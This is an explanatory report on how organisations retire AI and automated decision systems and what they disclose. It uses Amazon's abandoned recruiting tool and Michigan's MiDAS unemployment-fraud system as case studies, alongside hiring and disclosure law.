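# How organisations retire AI systems and what they disclose when they do

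## What it means to retire an AI system

An organisation retires an AI system when it decides, by choice or under compulsion, to stop using the system, or one of its functions, for good. Companies and public bodies use AI systems for tasks such as ranking job applicants, picking benefit claims for fraud checks and answering customers' questions. Many of these systems are retired because they make too many mistakes, cost more than they save, lose political support or run into trouble in court. Others work well enough until the supplier releases something newer. Engineers usually call retirement "decommissioning", and researchers who write about "abandonment" mean something similar.

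Official guidance treats retirement as the last phase of a system's life. *AI system lifecycle*, a page of the Australian government's technical standard for AI, lists three phases: discover, operate and retire. NIST, the US standards agency, advises organisations to decide in advance who may switch a system off and on what grounds, such as a risk above the level they tolerate, a fault they lack the capacity to fix, or the system's age. Most of this guidance is about switching a system off without breaking whatever depends on it. Less of it covers what to tell outsiders, who often learn of a retirement late or never.

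The owner of a system is the organisation with the power to stop it, whether it built or bought the system. *The Fall of an Algorithm* (Johnson, Andalibi and colleagues, 2024) uses "algorithm owner" in nearly this sense. One product can have many owners, each with power over its own use. If forty police forces license the same program and one lets its licence lapse, that force has retired the program, but the other 39 and the supplier have not. A retirement is forced when a court, legislature or regulator requires it, but the owner still has to carry it out and still has information to disclose.

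The words "or one function of it" are there because an owner can drop the harmful part of a system and keep the rest. Suppose a benefits agency's software stores claims and also decides, by itself, which claimants have committed fraud. The agency can hand the fraud decisions back to its staff and keep storing claims in the same software. The software would then no longer make the decisions that mattered to the people accused. The Australian standard's *Decommission* page says that decommissioning covers the entire production system, and it treats retiring a model or a set of data as a separate activity. That suits an engineer planning a shutdown, but it would not cover the agency in the example.

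### Where retirement ends and something else begins

Repairing a system means changing it while keeping it in use. The owner might retrain the model on better data, change a threshold, or have a caseworker review the score before a decision is made. Adding a caseworker counts as a retirement if the caseworker really makes the decision, because the software no longer does. If the caseworker approves whatever the screen shows, little changes in practice. An announcement that staff now make the final decision could describe either case.

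A suspension is a stop that the owner announces as temporary or can reverse. Almost any stop is technically reversible, since a copy of the software usually survives somewhere, so it is more useful to ask whether the owner is keeping the option of restarting the system. NIST covers removal "either temporarily or permanently" in one set of instructions, and the two jobs probably are similar for an engineer. The difference matters to someone waiting for a corrected decision, because a suspension gives the owner a reason to leave old decisions alone until a review is over. A suspension can also become a retirement with no announcement and no retirement date, if the review ends or is never finished and the system doesn't come back.

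Most new versions of software retire nothing. The collection of abandoned systems in *To Build or Not to Build?* (Chappidi and Singh, 2026) excludes those that the owner only updated or later brought back, and the same exclusion makes sense for retirement. Replacement by a different system is harder to classify, because a retired system can have a successor, meaning a later system that takes over its task, design or data. A rough test is whether something with its own name, contract or legal basis ended. By this test, retraining a model inside the same fraud-scoring program is not a retirement. Withdrawing a chatbot model that a company sold as a separately named product is a retirement, even if the company presents the next model as an upgrade.

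Retirement requires that a system was in use, so it excludes projects that nobody ever used. Chappidi and Singh's "abandonment" is broader because it can happen at any stage, including before the first use. They use a separate term, "non-development", for a decision not to build a proposed system. Johnson and colleagues' term also covers decisions not to build, but only when the reason is actual or possible harm, whereas a system can be retired for any reason, including money. Use matters because if a tool never influenced a decision, nobody has a decision to question. A trial counts as use once its output has informed a decision about a real person. Owners have an interest in describing a tool as an experiment, and outsiders seldom have the records to check.

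### Fixed rules and machine learning

Several well-known retirements involved systems that used no machine learning. In machine learning, a program derives its own rule from past examples that developers give it. In a fixed-rule system, a person writes the rule, such as one that stops a payment if the rent a tenant declares differs from the landlord's figure by more than 10 per cent. Both kinds are automated decision systems, meaning software that makes or influences decisions about people.

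Definitions of AI differ on whether a fixed rule counts. *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — AI system life cycle processes*, a standard from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC, covers machine learning and "heuristic" systems, which run on rules of thumb. Johnson and colleagues include hand-coded rules too. The Council of Europe (2024), a human-rights organisation of European states, defines AI more narrowly in its convention on AI, as a system that "infers" from its input how to generate predictions, recommendations or decisions. A government lawyer could argue that a hand-written rule infers nothing. If that argument holds, a duty that applies only to "AI" would not cover some of the crudest systems.

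Rule-based systems belong in this report because a tenant whose payment stops gets the same letter whether the decision came from a fixed rule or a learned model, and a mistake in a rule affects every file that matches it. Agencies also have less reason to withhold information about fixed rules, since they can state such a rule in one sentence, while the owner of a learned model may be unable to explain a particular score.

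By contrast, a chatbot is plainly AI but usually makes no decisions about the people who talk to it. Retiring it still takes something away from them, and most of the questions one would ask a benefits agency about retiring a system also apply to the chatbot's maker.

### What outlasts a shutdown

*The Algorithmic Imprint* (Ehsan, Singh and colleagues, 2022) calls the period after an organisation stops using an algorithm the algorithm's "afterlife", and argues that removing an algorithm does not by itself undo its effects.

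An AI system can keep affecting people after an organisation switches it off. Suppose a city buys a program that gives every housing-benefit claim a risk score from 1 to 10, and staff stop payment on a 9 or 10 until the claimant brings in papers. In January the program confuses a tenant with the previous occupant of her flat and gives her a 9, so her payments stop. The city switches the program off in March, but her payments do not restart, because the city made the decision to stop them and nobody has reopened it. The 9 is still in her file in June, when she applies for childcare support and another caseworker sees it. Staff still ask tenants in her street for extra papers, because they based their checklist on the program's flags. The supplier sells the same program to the next county, and a copy of the model remains on a server.

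Putting the January decision right requires redress, which means correcting past decisions, refunding money or compensating the people affected. Switching off the system does none of this. Someone has to find and review the decisions that relied on the score, which is only possible if the city kept a record of them.

Frimpong (2026), in *AI Debris*, proposes questions that an auditor could ask an organisation after it withdraws an AI system. Do current records still contain classifications that the system produced? Does the workflow still assume its outputs? Could staff still do the old task competently without the software? Can the organisation name anyone who is responsible today for putting things right? These questions suggest where to look, but they do not show how often an auditor would find anything.

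The city can end its contract with the supplier and tell others why, but it cannot recall the program from another county that has bought it.

Deleting the model and everything kept with it protects the tenant's privacy and prevents an unannounced restart, but it also destroys the evidence she would need in a dispute. NIST warns that indiscriminate deletion may be inappropriate because a regulator or court may later want to examine the system, and suggests that organisations store retired models for a set period alongside the active ones. *Statement 41* of the Australian standard requires agencies to keep the system's compliance records for future audits and inquiries, and to wipe or repurpose the machines that ran it. ISO/IEC (2023), a standard on the data life cycle, lists decommissioning data and decommissioning the system as separate stages. An owner that wants to be clear therefore has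 to say what happened to the tenant's data as well as that the system was shut down.

### Who needs to be told

An owner can disclose a retirement to the people affected, to the public or to a regulator, and a disclosure that is useful to one may not help another. The tenant needs to know that a score played a part in her case and where to complain. A press release helps her only if she reads it and realises that it concerns her. The public, which in practice often means journalists, researchers and elected councillors, needs to know how many people were affected, how much money was involved and what went wrong. Some governments keep public registers of the automated systems in use, which could include these facts. A regulator can examine material that an owner will not publish, such as source code or the personal files behind a disputed score, and some laws already require owners to send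 an authority an incident report after serious harm. If the regulator keeps this information confidential, the tenant still does not find out that a score affected her case.

The Council of Europe's convention comes closest to making this a legal duty. Article 14 requires participating states to ensure that owners document relevant information about systems that could significantly affect human rights, give it to authorised bodies and, "where appropriate and applicable", pass it on to the people affected. The information must be enough for those people to contest a decision. The article does not mention retirement, but it is not limited to systems that are still running, so a decision by a retired one would seem to qualify. It makes no provision for informing the general public. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States were among those that signed in September 2024 (European Commission,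 2025), but signing alone does not bind them to the terms.

Guidance on retiring AI systems can overlook the person who was judged. Under *Statement 40* of the Australian standard, agencies must tell "all affected parties – employees, partners, and users" about the schedule, the reasons and the expected impacts, which is more than most guidance asks for. But the tenant is not an employee or a partner, and she never used the program; city staff used it on her. An agency could therefore follow the wording without notifying her. Johnson and colleagues call people in her position subjects rather than users, and note that subjects may not know the algorithm exists.

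### Five questions to put to an owner

The same few questions apply to a hiring tool, a welfare scheme and a commercial chatbot, so the three systems can be compared.

1. Did the owner say that the system stopped, and when?
2. Did it say why?
3. Did it say how the system worked?
4. Did it say whom the system affected?
5. Did it say what happens to the system's past decisions and data?

A tenant whose payments the city stopped needs the program's start and end dates to work out whether it was running at the time. Owners can easily forget to give the start date when they announce the end. The dates may also determine whether she can still appeal, if the time limit depends on when she could first have known that something was wrong.

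When a city stops using a program that gave a tenant a score of 9, its reason for stopping can help her judge how much to doubt the decision about her. If the city's licence ran out, she learns little about whether the score was wrong. If the city found that the program was mixing up tenants, she has grounds to challenge it. But a stated reason is weak evidence on its own, because a city may find it easier to cite cost when the real problem was error, even if what it says about the cost is true.

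Under the convention's sensible test, the tenant should be told enough about how the system worked to contest the decision. She needs to know what data the program used about her, which result counted against her and what staff did with it. She does not need the source code. Owners of fraud-detection systems object that publishing the warning signs teaches people to avoid them. This objection is serious while the system is running but much weaker after it is retired, unless a successor system uses the same signs. In that case, the tenant has even more reason to want them.

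People who do not know that software played a part in their case cannot ask about it, so the best way for an organisation to disclose who was affected is to write to each of them. The second best is to publish the total, which shows how large the problem was. A breakdown by group may also show a tenant, for example, that people like her received a disproportionate share of high scores. This is mostly not a problem with chatbots, because users know they used them, but it still leaves the question of how many people relied on the chatbot and for what.

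Disclosure about past decisions and data can lead to compensation or a corrected file. It matters a great deal whether the city reopens cases itself or reviews them only for people who apply. Requiring an application puts the work on the people who know least about what happened, even though the city has the files. The tenant also needs to know whether her score of 9 stays in her record, which other offices received it, and whether the city will use old scores to build the next program.

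All five questions are about what the owner disclosed. A leak, a lawsuit or a public inquiry can reveal every fact on the list even if the owner volunteers none of them. Disclosure can also come too late to help the people affected. If the city gives the shutdown date only when questioned five years later, it has answered the question, but the tenant may already have lost her right to appeal.

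## Amazon's recruiting tool, known only through a leak

Between 2014 and early 2017, Amazon built and then abandoned a set of programs for rating job candidates. The project became public on 10 October 2018, when Reuters published *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (Dastin, 2018), based on the accounts of five anonymous people who knew about it. Nearly everything known about the tool outside Amazon still comes from them.

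According to these sources, Amazon set up a team at its Edinburgh engineering hub to build software that could crawl the web and spot people worth recruiting. The team grew to around a dozen people and built 500 models, each for particular job functions and locations. It taught each model to recognise about 50,000 terms that appeared on past candidates' résumés. The tool scored candidates from one to five stars, much as shoppers rate products. One source said Amazon wanted to feed in 100 résumés, get back the top five and hire those people.

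### How the models came to mark down "women's"

By 2015 Amazon had realised that the models were not rating candidates for software and other technical jobs in a gender-neutral way. They gave lower scores to résumés containing the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and to graduates of two all-women's colleges. The models had learned this penalty, which no engineer had written in, from patterns in ten years of résumés sent to the company, most of them from men.

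Part of the explanation is that the models gave little weight to skills that were common among IT applicants, such as the ability to write various kinds of code. That makes statistical sense, because a term on almost every résumé cannot distinguish one applicant from another. But it left the scores to depend on the rest of the résumé, including its style. One source said the models favoured verbs that male engineers use more often, such as "executed" and "captured".

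Why the models treated "women's" as a bad sign depends on what they compared, which Reuters' sources did not explain. In an invented example, 1,000 past résumés include 900 from men and 100 from women. If one woman in five used the word and no man did, it would appear on 20 résumés, or 2 per cent of the total.

Suppose first that a model scores how closely a new applicant resembles Amazon's past applicants rather than the general public. The word "women's" might appear on 10 per cent of résumés from the general public, where there are as many women as men, but on only 2 per cent of those from Amazon's past applicants. The model would then treat the word as evidence that the new applicant is unlike past ones, and lower the score. The male majority among past applicants is enough to produce this penalty. Goodman has this sort of model in mind in *Why Amazon's Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated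 Against Women*, a piece for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), when she calls it virtually guaranteed that such a program will reproduce the existing workforce.

Suppose instead that a model compares the applicants Amazon hired with those it turned down, and that Amazon had hired 10 per cent of the men and 5 per cent of the women. Of the 20 applicants with the word on their résumés, one got a job, compared with 94 of the other 980, or nearly 10 per cent, so the model marks the word down. If Amazon had hired women at the same rate as men, two of the 20 would have got jobs and the word would not have helped to predict who was hired, however few women applied. With this design, the penalty is a sign that Amazon's human recruiters had been turning women down more often. Frimpong describes the training data as previous hiring decisions, but Dastin mentions only submitted résumés, so it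 isn't clear that the tool worked this way.

Amazon edited the programs to make them neutral to the particular terms it had found, but the sources said this did not rule out other, equally discriminatory ways of sorting people. Terms such as "softball" and "sorority" are also more common on women's résumés, and if engineers retrain a model without "women's", much of the weight that word carried can shift to them. Neutralising "women's" also has no effect on "executed", which raises men's scores. With 50,000 terms and 500 models, Amazon could hardly have checked every term by hand.

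Comparing the scores of men and women is more reliable, because it reveals a gap whichever words cause it. The engineers still have to work out how to close the gap. Reuters' sources did not say how Amazon noticed the problem or whether it made this comparison after the edits.

### Two reasons for stopping

The sources gave a reason for the shutdown besides the bias that made the headline. They said that problems with the underlying data led the models to recommend unqualified people for all kinds of jobs, and that the results were almost random when Amazon ended the project. Both problems could have existed at once, because scores can be nearly useless as a guide to ability and still be lower for women on average. The sources did not describe the data problems. One guess is that splitting the résumés among 500 models left some models with only a handful of examples of a given term, so that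 coincidences looked like patterns.

Retellings have tended to state more firmly that Amazon ended the project because of bias. Meyer's same-day Fortune article, *Amazon Reportedly Killed an AI Recruitment System* (2018), mentions the random recommendations but also reports that the team decided it was impossible to stop the discrimination. Frimpong attributes the ending to bias that Amazon could not reliably correct. In Dastin's story, executives "lost hope" for the project, which could refer to either problem. A woman who applied at the time would want to know which it was. If Amazon stopped because of bias, it had reason to think that it might have treated women like her unfairly, whereas if it stopped because the tool didn't work, it may have thought only that it had wasted money.

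Amazon had disbanded the team by the start of 2017, probably a year or more after it discovered the bias. The public learned of the tool about 21 months later.

### Whether recruiters used it

Amazon declined to comment on the technology's problems, but said the tool "was never used by Amazon recruiters to evaluate candidates". Dastin's sources said recruiters looked at its recommendations when searching for new hires, but never relied solely on its rankings. Dastin reported that Amazon did not elaborate, and did not dispute that recruiters had looked at the recommendations.

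Amazon seems to have issued its denial after the story first ran. The denial is missing from Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a reprint of what looks like an earlier version of the Reuters text. In that version, Amazon declined to comment on the recruiting engine but said it was committed to diversity and equality. Fortune updated its article to add the denial.

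Both accounts could be true if "evaluate" has a narrow meaning. A recruiter might open a list of developers rated by the program, write to the top few and interview them in the usual way. The recruiter could then honestly say that people did all the evaluating. But a woman rated low because of her chess club would not be contacted or told that the list existed.

Amazon's recruiters reportedly "looked at" the tool's rankings, which leaves unclear whether the tool was ever deployed. If the rankings influenced whom recruiters contacted, the tool was deployed and Amazon later retired it. If recruiters only checked whether the rankings were any good, and contacted the people they would have contacted anyway, then Amazon abandoned an experiment and has no past decisions to correct.

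Amazon's logs might show how recruiters used the tool, if they recorded which recommendations recruiters opened and whom they then contacted. But outsiders have no access to any such logs and cannot question the anonymous sources. Frimpong notes that the tool never had an independent audit and that Amazon has disclosed no post-mortem. Applicants can't provide much evidence either. Goodman and other critics told Reuters that suing an employer over automated hiring could be extremely difficult, because candidates might never know the software was used.

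Amazon answered at most one of the five disclosure questions. It did not say when or why it ended the project, or how the models worked; all of that came from the sources. Its denial answers the question of whom the tool affected by implying that it affected no candidates. If so, there were no past decisions to review, but there would still have been ten years of résumés and any scores the models had produced, and Amazon did not say what became of them.

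### What survived and what came later

One of Dastin's sources said in 2018 that Amazon was still using a "much-watered down version" of the tool after the project ended, for rudimentary chores such as removing duplicate candidate profiles from databases. Another said that a new team in Edinburgh was going to try automated screening again, this time with a focus on diversity. The story does not describe what that team built.

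In late 2022 ERE, a news site for recruiters, described another leaked document, an internal Amazon paper from 2021 that the technology site Recode had reported on. The paper concerned a system called Automated Applicant Evaluation, or AAE, which tries to predict which applicants for certain corporate and warehouse jobs will succeed. It sends those people straight to an interview without a human recruiter's involvement. It reportedly looks for applications that resemble the résumés of high-performing current employees.

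According to the paper, the model was about as precise as the manual process and was "not evidencing adverse impact", meaning it did not select people from a protected group at a markedly lower rate. ERE gives no figures for either claim. Choosing people who resemble the current staff carries the risk that Goodman describes, so Amazon's method of testing for adverse impact matters a good deal.

ERE calls the old tool an "earlier version" of this technology, but offers no evidence of a connection. AAE is a successor in a loose sense, because it does a similar job for the same company. There is no public evidence that it reused the old models, data or staff, or that the second Edinburgh team was involved.

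Amazon has since published an undated page on how it uses AI in hiring. For some types of role, it uses machine learning to pick candidates who can move forward without waiting for a recruiter to review their résumés, and recruiters look at everyone else. That sounds much like AAE, although Amazon doesn't use the name. The software can advance a candidate by itself but cannot reject one. This is a real safeguard, though people who wait for a recruiter may find fewer interview places left. Amazon says it studies each tool before launch and then monitors outcomes by gender and race. It also says successful candidates tend to be more diverse when it uses the tool. It gives no numbers and does not mention the earlier project.

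### What hiring law in 2026 would require

New York City, California and Illinois adopted their current rules on hiring AI after Amazon's project ended. Suppose an employer used the same tool today, and its recruiters looked at the rankings but did not rely on them alone.

New York City's *Local Law 144 of 2021* bars employers from using an "automated employment decision tool" unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year and the employer has published a summary of the results. The employer must give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice that it will use the tool, and tell them which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess. It must also provide its data retention policy and the type and source of the data collected for the tool on written request, if these are not already on its website.

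The audit's main measure is the impact ratio. The New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives the example of a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". It scores 54.3 per cent of men and 44.7 per cent of women above the median, and dividing the women's rate by the men's gives an impact ratio of 0.82. Such an audit could have detected a gap at Amazon without anyone having to guess which words caused it, but it would not have forced Amazon to act. According to the department's guidance, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), Local Law 144 requires no specific steps after a bad result, although the ordinary discrimination laws still apply.

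The law might well not have covered Amazon's tool. The city's rule applies only if the employer relies on a tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Recruiters who merely consult a ranking do none of these. *New York Lawmakers Aim to Close Loopholes*, an article from the law firm Fisher Phillips, describes how employers can avoid the law by keeping human managers in the predominant role. The guidance also excludes scanning a résumé bank and contacting people who have not applied for a specific job, and the Edinburgh team's goal was to find such people.

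When the law does cover a tool, the employer must post the audit summary and the date it started using the tool, and leave both online for at least six months after the last use. It does not have to post the end date or a reason, or write to people the tool has already scored. If the last use was on 1 March, the page can come down in September. A candidate who reads it in June cannot tell that the employer has stopped using the tool, and one who looks the following year may find no page.

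Enforcement of the law has been weak too. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city had reviewed 32 published bias audits and found one problem, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential problems in the same 32 (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

California's rules, which took effect on 1 October 2025, are broader (Waddell, Rosenquist and colleagues, *California Approves Landmark AI Employment Regulations*, 2025). According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), they cover systems that "facilitate" human decisions about recruitment, hiring and promotion, which would probably include a ranking that recruiters consult. Employers must also keep employment records, including automated-decision data, for at least four years (California Civil Rights Department, *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval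 for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination*, 2025).

This duty applies to the records, so dropping the tool should not end it. Had it applied to Amazon, the company would have had to keep a ranking made in December 2016 until at least December 2020, two years after the Reuters story. Such records could show whether recruiters acted on the rankings. But the duty is only to keep the records, and an applicant would need some reason to suspect the tool before trying to obtain them.

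Illinois added rules on AI in employment decisions to its Human Rights Act, effective 1 January 2026. Under these rules, an employer violates civil rights law if its AI has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, whatever the employer intended (Cunningham and Witt, 2026, *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions*). An employer also violates the law by failing to notify employees that it is using AI for covered employment purposes. As of June 2026, the state had postponed its rulemaking and had not settled what the notice must contain. Cunningham and Witt mention no duty to give notice when an employer stops using a tool. A Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027 will require more detailed notices, including the tool's trade name and the sources of its data, but these also concern tools in use.

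The EU's AI Act classes recruitment software as high-risk, which brings duties to inform candidates and keep logs. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027, so they may not cover a tool dropped in 2026. The EU's general data protection law, which has applied since 2018, is more useful here. It lets people request the personal data an organisation holds about them, which would normally include a score from a retired tool. An employer can provide the score only if it still has it, and the same law bars employers from keeping personal data for longer than they need it.

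## Michigan's MiDAS, where a function stopped and the system stayed

From October 2013 to August 2015, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency let its MiDAS computer system decide that claimants had committed fraud, often without staff review. Those claimants found out about the software when the state billed them. The agency stopped the automated fraud findings in August 2015 but kept using MiDAS to process claims until November 2026.

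The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, cost $47 million and replaced a 30-year-old mainframe. It handled benefit claims and employers' taxes as well as fraud. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, its fraud function searched claimants' records for discrepancies, determined automatically whether they had committed fraud, and collected the money, including by intercepting tax refunds and garnishing wages. Lawyers who challenged its findings said it used preprogrammed algorithms, which suggests fixed rules rather than machine learning.

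### From a mismatch to a bill

Claimants reported their earnings weekly, but employers reported wages only quarterly. To compare the two, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency averaged a quarter's wages over its weeks. The US Department of Labor later disallowed this practice, as the agency acknowledged in *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). Suppose a roofer earns $1,300 a week for the first four weeks of January, loses the job, and claims benefits in February and March. The quarter's wages total $5,200, which averages $400 a week over 13 weeks. The roofer truthfully reports earning nothing in February, but the agency's figures show $400 a week. Australia's Robodebt scheme, which a royal commission later examined, produced false debts from averages in much the same way.

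When records conflicted, the agency sent the claimant a questionnaire, usually through an online account that people had little reason to check once their benefits had ended. Gerdes (2016), in *"Robo-Fraud" Determinations and Related Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency Issues in Bankruptcy Cases*, quotes the state's Auditor General on how it worked. The two questions were whether the claimant had intentionally provided false information to obtain benefits they were not entitled to, and why they had thought they were entitled to them. The agency treated a "yes" to the first as fraud. It also treated a "no" as fraud if the claimant ticked any of three particular answers to the second, including that they needed the money.

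The agency also treated a failure to reply as fraud, without warning people that it would. The auditor reviewed 60 fraud findings, 46 of which concerned 22 people who had not replied. Their penalties totalled $184,795, or about $8,400 per person. The auditor accepted that the agency's attempts to reach them met state and federal requirements, but thought that further attempts would have been fairer to them.

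Fraud requires intent, and nothing in this procedure tested it well. A mismatch shows that two records differ, and an unanswered form may only mean that the claimant had moved. The letter announcing the finding gave no facts, only a standard sentence that the claimant's actions indicated an intent to mislead. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. The penalty could be four times the overpayment, so a claimant overpaid by $6,000 could owe $30,000 including repayment.

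The Michigan Supreme Court described Grant Bauserman's case in *Bauserman v Unemployment Insurance Agency* (2022). He left a job at Eaton Aeroquip and drew unemployment benefits from September 2013 to March 2014. On 3 December 2014 the agency accused him of collecting benefits he was ineligible for and of intentionally misleading it. It said he owed $19,910, including penalties and interest. He protested online within the deadline, but the state's hearing office sent the case back to the agency. On 16 June 2015, with the dispute still open, the agency took his tax refund. Staff then reviewed what he had submitted and concluded that he had been eligible all along and had not misled anyone. On 30 September the agency declared its findings "null and void", and it later returned the money.

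Other claimants ran into gaps in the agency's own files. A Detroit Free Press investigation, also published by Government Technology as *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, used agency records and appeal rulings to show that staff had not transferred some data intact from the mainframe. Robert Kester, a landscaping worker, correctly reported that he had quit his job in August 2013, two months before MiDAS started. The agency denied him benefits, as is usual for people who quit, but later accused him of fraud. MiDAS also could not read documents that staff scanned into a separate filing system, so it missed replies that claimants had faxed.

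### Who noticed

Administrative law judges, who hear appeals against agency decisions, saw the problem early. In April 2014 the judge in Kester's case blamed a "glitch in the agency's new MiDAS system" and threw out the finding. At a hearing that Metro Times described in *Criminalizing the unemployed*, a lawyer told another judge that no person had considered the client's case, and the judge promptly dismissed the fraud claim. But each ruling helped only the person who had appealed, and the agency kept issuing automatic findings for more than a year after the ruling in Kester's case.

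Luke Shaefer, a social work professor, found the wider pattern in public statistics. He told FOX 17 that Michigan had recorded 27,000 fraud cases in 2014, about five times the usual number (*Unemployment fraud investigation*, 2015). In May 2015 Shaefer and Steve Gray, who ran a legal clinic for unemployed workers at the University of Michigan, sent a memorandum to the US Department of Labor, which oversees the state agency. Several claimants, a Detroit legal centre and the United Automobile Workers union sued the state in federal court that year.

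### The halt of August 2015

The state seems to have first disclosed the change in a television interview. FOX 17 had been asking for comment for months before the state called to offer one. On 6 August 2015 Stephanie Comai, director of the Talent Investment Agency, the unemployment agency's parent body, described "an enhancement to how we're handling fraud cases", as FOX 17 reported in *Unemployment agency significant changes on the way to avoid false fraud determinations* (2015). The computer would still flag discrepancies, but a member of staff would now examine each one before the agency found fraud. According to the Free Press, the automatic findings ended on 7 August.

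Comai therefore gave a date and a fair description of what was changing. She did not say that the earlier findings were unreliable, but she said the agency had asked the judges, who had a backlog of 23,000 hearings, to return about 8,500 cases for staff to review. FOX 17 reported no plan to write to the people the agency had already accused. Days later, Michigan Public's *Michigan's unemployment system is an automated mess* (2015) reported that state officials were still defending MiDAS as a way to save money and root out fraud.

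In court the state described the same change more broadly, arguing that it had voluntarily stopped using MiDAS and that the claims about computerised findings therefore left the court nothing to decide. Judge Robert Cleland of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan rejected this argument in *Zynda et al v. Arwood et al* in September 2016. He wrote that the state had not explained in any detail how it now decided fraud cases and that, for all he could tell, staff might simply "rubber-stamp" the results of a similar program. He also thought the state could return to its old method as soon as he dismissed the case.

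The state had pointed to a Department of Labor letter of October 2015 as a guarantee. Cleland noted that the letter did not prohibit computers in fraud decisions. It required agencies to verify a computer match independently before acting on it, and the state admitted that it was not binding law. John Philo, a lawyer at the Detroit centre, claimed in May 2016 that the state "continues to auto-adjudicate fraud cases", according to Michigan Public (2016). The agency maintained that staff had made every finding since August 2015. An outsider could not have determined which account was correct without access to the case files.

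For more than a year, the halt was closer to a suspension than a retirement, because only the agency's own choice and the risk of losing federal money prevented a restart. That changed over the winter. The Michigan Legislature's *House Bill No. 4982* (2016), which became law at the end of December, requires additional notice and examination before the agency can find fraud. In early February 2017 the state settled the federal case. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency announced in *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) that the agreement codified its new practices, which included mailing fraud notices as well as emailing them and delaying collection during appeals.

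The old findings remained in force after the halt. Gerdes, a bankruptcy lawyer, described in November 2016 how the agency was arguing in bankruptcy courts that fraud debts should survive a claimant's bankruptcy and that its own findings should count as proof. In January 2017, 17 months after the halt, Cleland approved an agreement under which the state stopped collecting on findings from the MiDAS period until staff had individually reviewed and reaffirmed them (Associated Press, 2017).

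### What the 93 per cent covers

The most quoted figure about MiDAS is its 93 per cent error rate. It comes from a partial review that the agency carried out in 2016 at the request of Sander Levin, a Michigan congressman. The governor's office had at first said that state law barred reopening cases more than a year old. Levin replied that, according to the Department of Labor, the limit did not apply when the state had failed to follow federal rules. *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (Michigan Building Trades, 2017) reports that the computer had flagged 53,633 cases. The agency reviewed 22,427 of them and found no fraud in 20,965.

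So the 93 per cent covers 42 per cent of the flagged cases, all decided by the computer alone. Levin pressed for a review of the rest, and in January 2017 the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency promised one in *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017). The agency published the final count that August in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

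| Result published | Who had made the finding | Cases reviewed | Share reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | Computer alone | 22,427 | 93% |
| May 2017 (interim) | Computer, with some staff involvement | 14,454 | 47.5% |
| August 2017 (full) | Computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| August 2017 (full) | Computer, then an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

The agency reversed 43,928 of the 62,784 findings in the full review, or 70 per cent. This is the best single figure for the whole period, and 85 per cent is the best one for the computer working alone. Both leave out 4,955 fraud cases that people had already taken through the appeals process. The Auditor General found that judges had upheld only 8 per cent of the agency's findings of intentional misrepresentation on appeal, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). The other 92 per cent included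 cases that judges had modified or sent back rather than reversed, and people with strong cases were probably more likely to appeal, so the appeal results are a poor guide to the other cases.

The number of computer-only cases nearly doubled, from 22,427 in the partial review to 40,195 in the full review, and the agency did not explain why. If the later total included all the earlier cases and their results stood, the agency reversed about 74 per cent of the remaining cases. The early batch may have been unusually bad, or the reviewers may have become stricter.

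A reversal also did not always mean that the claimant owed nothing. The agency said in August that most of the people concerned had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to cheat. If so, the computer had often correctly identified an overpayment but wrongly labelled it fraud, and the penalty was the main injustice. That is hard to reconcile with the agency's report in May that 72 per cent of the reversals in its interim review came from averaged wages, because an average cannot show that somebody was overpaid in a particular week. Those interim cases all had some staff involvement, so the computer-only cases might have looked different, but the agency published no breakdown of reasons for them.

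The staff-assisted cases suggest that putting a person in charge is not enough. They had a much lower reversal rate, but 44 per cent is still terrible. An investigator who applied the same averaging rule to the roofer would have reached the same false result as the computer. Stopping the automatic findings helped, but the agency also needed to stop averaging.

### What the state would not explain

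The agency published its review results in some detail but was much less willing to say what had gone wrong inside the system. In 2017 the Free Press asked Wanda Stokes, Comai's successor, whether staff had botched the transfer of data into MiDAS. Stokes would not say, and also would not say whether the system was faulty or the agency had misused it. A spokesman told the paper that most of the unemployment agency's leaders had changed since then. The paper had to piece together its explanation from judges' rulings and from reports by a contractor, CSG Government Solutions, obtained under the freedom of information law. CSG had mostly praised MiDAS but warned in May 2014 that converted cases often lacked the documents needed to support them.

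By the end of 2017, the public knew when the automatic findings had begun and ended, how many people they had affected, and how the agency had handled the old cases. Most of this information came from judges, auditors, reporters, a congressman and the claimants' lawyers. The state itself had announced the halt but had not fully explained the reasons for it.

### Refunds and the Bauserman case

Michigan paid claimants in two rounds of roughly equal size. The first refunded people whose findings the agency had reversed, and in August 2017 the agency put the total at more than $20.8 million. Many people with reversed findings got no payment because the agency had never collected anything from them. In the interim review, it owed a refund in only 13 per cent of reversals.

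Part of the money came from the agency's penalty and interest fund, which had grown from $3.1 million to $102.5 million in four years, according to MIRS News Service's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* (2017). State House Democrats complained that the refunds did not cover the late-payment charges and court costs that families had run up while the state held their money.

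Bauserman sued for damages in September 2015, on behalf of himself and others in his position. His lawyers argued that the state had violated the due process clause of Michigan's constitution, which bars the state from taking a person's property without proper notice and a chance to be heard. The state argued that he had filed too late, and then that the constitution gave him no right to damages.

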